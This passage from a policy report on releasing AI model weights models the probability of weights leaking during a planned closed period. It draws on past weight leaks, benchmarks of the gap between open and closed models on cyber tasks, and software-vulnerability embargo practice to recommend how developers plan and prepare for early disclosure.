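### Do the leaks show that restriction fails?

Weights got out earlier than the developer wanted in seven of the fifteen cases in the table, counting Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the reported leak of Llama 3.1. Two of the seven involved Meta, one of the richest companies in the world. One careless or determined person can leak weights that thousands of others have kept private. A pessimist could conclude that companies that keep weights private mostly inconvenience honest researchers, and that they should plan as if every model will become public.

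In six of the seven cases, though, someone outside the developer probably had the weights before they leaked. NovelAI is the only clear case of an outsider breaking in to get them. These leaks are therefore better evidence of the risk of sharing weights than of the risk to a developer that never shares them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this second reading, since it found no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. NovelAI looks like an exception, so the finding makes more sense if it covers only leading general-purpose models.

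On the second reading, leaks from shared files are weak evidence about weights on a company's servers, so they can't show that those weights are safe either. Evidence of safety has to come from services whose closed periods held, and the table has only six. Three of those periods lasted less than a month, and all six would still appear to have held if the weights had been stolen secretly. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

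Gated downloads have leaked so quickly that a developer using them should expect to lose control of the model within weeks. The risk of a leak is a much weaker argument against keeping a model on a hosted service, at least when the concern is that someone will publish the weights. The public record of leaks can't show whether hosting protects a model from a foreign intelligence agency, so a developer worried about that has to rely on its own security testing.

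## How long a delay can be planned when the weights may leak

A leak can cut short a developer's plan to hold back its weights for six months. If the developer can quantify the leak rate, it can estimate how likely the delay is to last the full six months and how many days of protection defenders will get on average.

### From a leak rate to a number of days

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of a leak within a year. If the risk is the same every day, the chance of a leak on any given day is about 0.19%, and the chance of no leak is 99.81%. A planned 180-day closed period lasts only if there is no leak on any of those days, and the chance of that is 0.9981^180, or about 71%.

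The chance that the weights don't leak during the planned period is e^(−rT), where r is the leak rate, T is the planned length, and e is about 2.718. A 50% yearly chance of a leak corresponds to a rate of 0.693 per year (the natural logarithm of 2), or 0.0019 per day.

The hundredth day of a plan protects people only if the weights haven't leaked by then. The probability of that is 83%, so the day counts on average as 0.83 of a protected day. Adding up all the days in a plan of length T this way gives an average protected time of (1 − exp(−rT))/r, which is about 152 days for a 180-day plan.

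Defenders would get the full 180 days in 71% of cases, and in the other 29% the weights would leak after 85 days on average. The overall average is 152 days, though hardly any plan would provide exactly that.

| Planned length | Chance of lasting | Average protected time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 94% | 29 days |
| 55 days | 90% | 52 days |
| 90 days | 84% | 83 days |
| 180 days | 71% | 152 days |
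| 365 days | 50% | 263 days |
| 730 days | 25% | 395 days |

A developer that wants to be 90% sure of keeping its promise can therefore promise a closed period of only about 55 days. That limit depends heavily on the assumed leak rate. If the yearly chance of a leak were 10%, the same developer could promise a full year, and if it were 90%, only about 17 days.

### Adding holders

Suppose the developer gives copies of the weights to N holders, each with the same chance p of leaking its copy during the closed period. If the holders don't influence one another, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

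If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with a thousand. With 4,000 holders, the number of researchers who reportedly received LLaMA, the chance is 98%.

Better screening can't easily offset a large number of holders. To keep the total chance of a leak below 10%, a developer with ten holders needs each one's chance of leaking to be below about 1 in 95. With a thousand holders, each one's chance must be below about 1 in 9,500, and an application form probably couldn't distinguish someone that reliable from someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance.

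Counting organisations instead of people can also leave out most of the risk. A single employee of a customer leaked miqu. If ten companies each let 50 employees open the file, and each employee has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 39%. Applying the same 0.1% to each company instead would give only about 1%.

The developer's own servers add to the risk. If they have a 5% chance of a break-in each year, and each of a thousand holders has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights each year, the holders account for about 95% of the total leak rate, so making the servers perfectly secure would barely reduce the risk.

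The assumption that holders act independently is doubtful, and it can make the estimated chance of a leak too high or too low. Ten holders that use the same outside server share one risk of a break-in, so their combined chance of a leak is lower than if their risks were separate. But p may rise with N, because someone who is one of 4,000 holders may feel much safer posting a file than someone who is one of four. People who trade early copies in the same online community may also come to see leaking as normal, as some Stable Diffusion users apparently did.

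### When the danger changes over time

The risk that a shared copy will leak seems to fall over time, whereas a constant leak rate implies that weights kept private for 100 days are no safer than they were on the first day. The three gated downloads that leaked did so within two weeks, perhaps because a holder who wants to share a file has little reason to wait. A developer that gets through the first month after handing out copies without a leak can probably be a little more confident about the second. The risk rises again during launch preparations.

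The formula works for a leak rate that changes over time if the developer adds up the daily rates instead of multiplying one rate by T. But the timing of the risk matters even when the total is the same. A 180-day plan whose only leak risk is a 10% chance on day 10, when copies go out, loses 17 days on average (10% of the remaining 170). If that risk falls on day 177 instead, during launch preparation, the average loss is about seven hours. Both plans have a 90% chance of lasting the full 180 days, so that percentage alone is a poor guide to how much protection a plan offers.

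This is a reason to hand out copies late. If outside researchers can do their early work through a hosted service and receive the weights only on day 150, the same 10% chance of a leak shortens the closed period by an average of three days instead of 17. The researchers would then have less time to study the model's internals, which may be what the developer most wanted them to do.

### What leak rate the known cases support

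The usual way to estimate a constant leak rate is to divide the number of leaks by the total time at risk. LLaMA, the first Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 leaked after roughly 27 days combined, which gives a rate of about 11% a day. At that rate, a gated download planned for 30 days would have a 4% chance of reaching the end without a leak.

The true chance of lasting 30 days is almost certainly higher, because successes often go unreported. If five other closed periods had each lasted 30 days without being reported, the estimated leak rate would fall to about 1.7% a day and the chance of lasting 30 days would rise to 60%, turning a nearly hopeless plan into a reasonable gamble. Nobody knows how many unreported successes there were.

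Estimates for closed deployments are even less certain. The seven hosted models in the previous section's table, from NovelAI to Mistral Large 4, stayed private for a total of about 1,040 days, and Grok 3 accounts for more than half of that. One of the seven leaked, which gives a yearly leak chance of about 30%. With only one leak, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 86%, so a developer could use these cases to defend almost any plan.

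A short record without leaks doesn't prove much. Suppose a company has completed ten comparable closed periods without a leak. If each had a 26% chance of a leak, the company would still get through all ten about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, the record rules out only leak chances above about 26%. To rule out chances above 10%, the company would need 29 periods in a row without a leak.

Those periods would also have to be about as long as the one the company is planning.

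For now, a developer probably has to estimate the leak rate by judgement, based on who holds copies of the weights and what its security tests find. It should then check whether its plan still makes sense if the rate is three times higher.

### Whether a possible leak calls for a short delay

Average protection keeps rising as the planned delay gets longer, even when the weights may leak. With a 50% yearly chance of a leak, it is 152 days for a 180-day plan and 263 days for a one-year plan, and it approaches 527 days for a plan with no end date.

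Each extra planned day adds less protection than the one before. The first 180 planned days give 152 days of protection, while the next 185 add only 111. Whether the later days are worthwhile depends on the drawbacks of staying closed longer, which keeps useful weights from researchers and small companies and may lead the developer to lose users to rivals.

Suppose each planned day of delay brings a benefit b if the weights are still private, and a loss c whether or not they have leaked. If weights leak at a constant rate r per day, the last day of a T-day plan has an expected benefit of b × exp(−rT). The developer should add days until that benefit falls to c, which gives a best length of ln(b/c)/r days.

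At the 50% yearly leak rate, the best planned delay is exactly a year if a protected day does twice as much good as harm. If it does only 10% more good than harm, the best delay is about 50 days. Doubling the leak rate halves both delays. If a protected day does more harm than good, the developer shouldn't delay at all, however strong its security.

This calculation assumes that the drawbacks of the delay continue for every planned day, even after a leak. They do if the developer sticks to its timetable, because researchers who respect the licence keep waiting while everybody else uses the leaked copy. If the developer instead lifts the restriction once the weights are out, most of the drawbacks end when the benefit does. Each day is then worth b − c while the weights stay private and nothing afterwards. The leak rate still affects how likely the developer is to reach day 300, but is no longer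 a reason to stop at day 299.

Leak risk therefore calls for a shorter delay mainly when the developer can't or won't change its plan after a leak.

The value of a closed day also changes over time. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. The first month of a head start can evidently be very valuable, and later months are probably less valuable once the easier bugs are gone.

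Mozilla may have gained more than most. A social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news article, describes a study of 13 large companies with early access to Mythos. These companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms from elsewhere. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, which could bias the comparison, and a count of disclosed flaws doesn't show how many were serious.

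Other defences provide almost no protection until they are finished. If one takes 150 days to build, a 140-day delay has nearly all the drawbacks of a 150-day delay and none of the benefit. The developer should either hold the weights for longer than 150 days or release them much sooner.

Because the weights may leak, planners can't treat the whole planned period as a certain head start. Suppose a power company has 180 days to do a 30-day job and a 150-day job, one after the other. If it starts with the long job, it has a 75% chance of finishing that job before a leak and a 71% chance of finishing the short one. If it starts with the short job, the chances are 94% for the short job and 71% for the long one. Doing the short job first therefore raises that job's chance by 23 percentage points and lowers the long job's by four. A company that assumed it had the full 180 days would have no reason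 to care about the order.

### The limit set by rivals

Rivals can also end a head start by publishing an equally capable model. Most estimates of how long this takes them fall between four and seven months.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

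*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests hacking with 70 short tasks, each covering a particular skill, and with simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One network requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer networks, and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

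A newer estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. In October 2026, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before. Other tests give a less consistent picture:

- Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
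- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.
- CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.
- In November, the testing company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax reported that a downloadable DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, against about 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder network it reached 21 of 31 objectives, against 27.

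A gap in scores doesn't convert directly into months. The gap can also differ by ability, since a model can match its rivals at finding flaws while being far behind at exploiting them, so a developer should use the gap for the ability it is worried about. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a developer with an unusually capable model may have longer than seven months.

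A rival's release can greatly reduce the protection that a long closed period provides. At a 50% yearly leak rate, a one-year closed period gives 263 protected days on average if no rival publishes an equal model. The average falls to about 109 days if a rival publishes one after four months, and to about 175 days if it does so after seven. Extending the closed period beyond the rival's release adds no protection.

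These estimates measure how long open models take to catch up with the closed frontier, so they are a poor guide for a developer that is behind the frontier. A company like Z.ai needs to estimate when the next open-weight developer will overtake it, which can happen much sooner. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it after its June release. Kimi K3 beat it in July, and GLM-5.3, published in August, led Epoch's cyber ranking by October. The tests differed, but a six-month delay for any of these models would probably have outlasted its lead.

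The gap between open and closed models also depends on how soon open-weight developers publish their weights. Recently they have done so within weeks of launching a service. If the leading ones all waited six months, open models would fall further behind and every closed developer would have more time. One company can't achieve this by waiting alone unless it is well ahead of the others.

Hardware limits give defenders some extra time against hobbyists and small criminal groups. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A model that needs a data centre may appear months before an equally capable one that runs at home.

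### What embargoes on software flaws can teach

Software security has a much longer record of planned secrecy. When a researcher finds a serious flaw, the companies that need to fix it often agree to an embargo, in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret until a set date. This gives the companies time to write patches before criminals learn about the flaw.

One of the best-documented arrangements is linux-distros, a private mailing list for the security teams of 20 versions of the Linux operating system. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred. Openwall also publishes how long each embargo lasted. Three from early 2026 lasted 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days, so people do use most of the time allowed.

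The list's administrator, who writes as Solar Designer, argued in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* (2012) that short embargoes are preferable because they leave less time for leaks, for other people to discover the flaw and for accidental early releases. They also spare vendors who have finished their patches from waiting for slower ones. Marc Deslauriers, a list member, objected that a week was very little time to prepare and test an update, and that a lower maximum would make everybody miss the date and put users at risk. Solar Designer doubted that everybody would miss it but accepted that there was a tradeoff. The maximum is still 14 days.

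Some flaws need far longer embargoes. Meltdown and Spectre, two weaknesses in modern processors, let one program read another's data. Information Security Buzz reported that researchers told the vendors about the flaws in July 2017 and that the embargo was due to end on 9 January 2018. The details came out on 3 January instead, according to Flashpoint.

A secret can come out early even if nobody leaks it. Vendors had to change their software before the planned disclosure date, and outsiders noticed the changes and started guessing. Willison (2018) thought the most important public clues were patches to Linux, whose code anybody can read. He found it amazing that so many companies had kept the secret until a week before that date.

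Measured the same way as a closed period, the embargo lost six of its roughly 190 days, or about 3%. Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work* judged that the patches were ready by the time it ended, and Microsoft already had fixes for 41 of 45 supported versions of Windows. Losing the end of a head start does much less damage if defenders have finished most of their work.

On 30 April 2026, Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a Linux flaw he had discovered, called Dirty Frag, to the Linux maintainers, according to The Record. On 7 May he sent the details to the linux-distros mailing list with a five-day embargo. Someone else published a working exploit the same day, when no patch existed. The maintainers had already had a week, but the distributors on the list lost almost the entire embargo.

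LWN, a Linux news site, reported at the time that nobody knew whether the early disclosure of Dirty Frag came from a leak or a separate discovery. Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* later said that a developer named Trevor had worked out the attack from public changes to the code.

This kind of rediscovery is becoming cheaper. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to build working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A vendor that publishes its code changes early may therefore have less time than before to deliver them.

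The 14-day limit on linux-distros isn't a good guide to how long a developer can withhold weights. A few sentences can reveal a software flaw, and anyone who reads the right code can find it independently. Weights may take up more than a terabyte, and an outsider can't work them out by reading. Members of linux-distros also have a strong reason to keep the secret, because a leak endangers their own users. Somebody with an early copy of a model may instead believe that the public should have it. So weights held on a developer's own servers can plausibly stay private much longer than a flaw known to 20 teams, but copies given to a thousand enthusiasts may leak within 14 days.

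The two kinds of delay also end differently. An embargo on a software flaw ends when a patch is ready, and knowledge of the flaw loses most of its value to criminals once people have installed the patch. No patch makes a released model harmless, because it can keep finding new flaws for as long as people run it. Developers have no equally clear point at which defenders are ready.

The length of an embargo depends on the work that must be done during it. Solar Designer prefers a week, but conceded in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) that 14 days might not be enough for processor flaws. A developer that announces a closed period without specifying what defenders should finish in that time cannot tell whether it should last two weeks or six months.

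### Preparing for an early end

The developer first has to notice that its weights have leaked. The linux-distros members have assigned Amazon to watch public channels for early disclosures, with SUSE as its backup. A model developer could likewise assign someone to watch file-sharing sites and forums, and could record a checksum of every weight file before sending out the first copy. It could then confirm an exact copy after downloading just one of the files. A quantised copy would have different checksums, so the developer would also need a hidden marker or a set of test questions to recognise it.

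Holders of early weights should have to report their own mistakes. A linux-distros member who causes a leak must inform the list urgently, investigate how far the information spread and explain what will prevent a repeat. A licence could require the same. A partner that discovers a laptop was stolen or a download page was public could then give the developer a few hours' warning, though the requirement won't make a deliberate leaker confess.

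The developer also needs to decide in advance whom to call. MacRumors (2018) reported that Intel told the US government's computer emergency team about Meltdown and Spectre only on 3 January, after the press had published the story. Intel said it had seen no sign of anybody exploiting the flaws. It also hadn't analysed whether they could affect critical infrastructure, because it didn't believe they would affect industrial control systems. A government agency can prepare for a dangerous model without receiving the weights, so the developer can warn it early without giving anyone else a copy.

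Safety material should be ready when the first copies go out, not on launch day. This includes the licence, any separate filters, advice for companies that run the model, and software for detecting its output. A filter won't stop deliberate misuse, but a company running a leaked copy in good faith could at least install it.

Defenders need measures they can apply quickly as well as more thorough fixes. Kim published a script that removed the vulnerable parts of Linux, so administrators could protect a machine before a patch existed, though the machine lost some features. A hospital could similarly prepare a list of services to disconnect if a model with strong hacking abilities leaked before the hospital had finished its upgrades.

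The hardest decision is whether to publish the official weights after a leak. Kim faced a similar decision about a software flaw. According to his timeline, quoted in the forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, he and the list agreed beforehand that he would publish his exploit if a third party published one during the embargo. That makes sense for a flaw, because publishing the details helps everyone else fix it.

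A rule to publish automatically after a leak would be riskier for weights, because an official release reaches many people who would never have looked for a torrent. It puts the model on fast servers and in cloud services, often with instructions. If a complete working copy is already easy to find and run, waiting mostly hurts people who obey the licence, and the developer should probably publish. If the copy is incomplete, only one thief has it, or the safety review has found something serious, the developer should keep its own weights private and help defenders instead. Developers should settle these conditions before a leak happens.

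A rival's release should be a separate trigger for reconsidering the planned release date. The developer can run each new open-weight model through the tests that led it to withhold its own model. Once one matches the withheld model on those tests, the restriction no longer gives defenders extra time to prepare for that ability.

The announcement can account for the risk of a leak by giving two dates. If the yearly chance of a leak is 50%, a developer planning a 180-day closed period would tell defenders that it intends to publish on day 180 but that they should finish their most urgent work by day 55.
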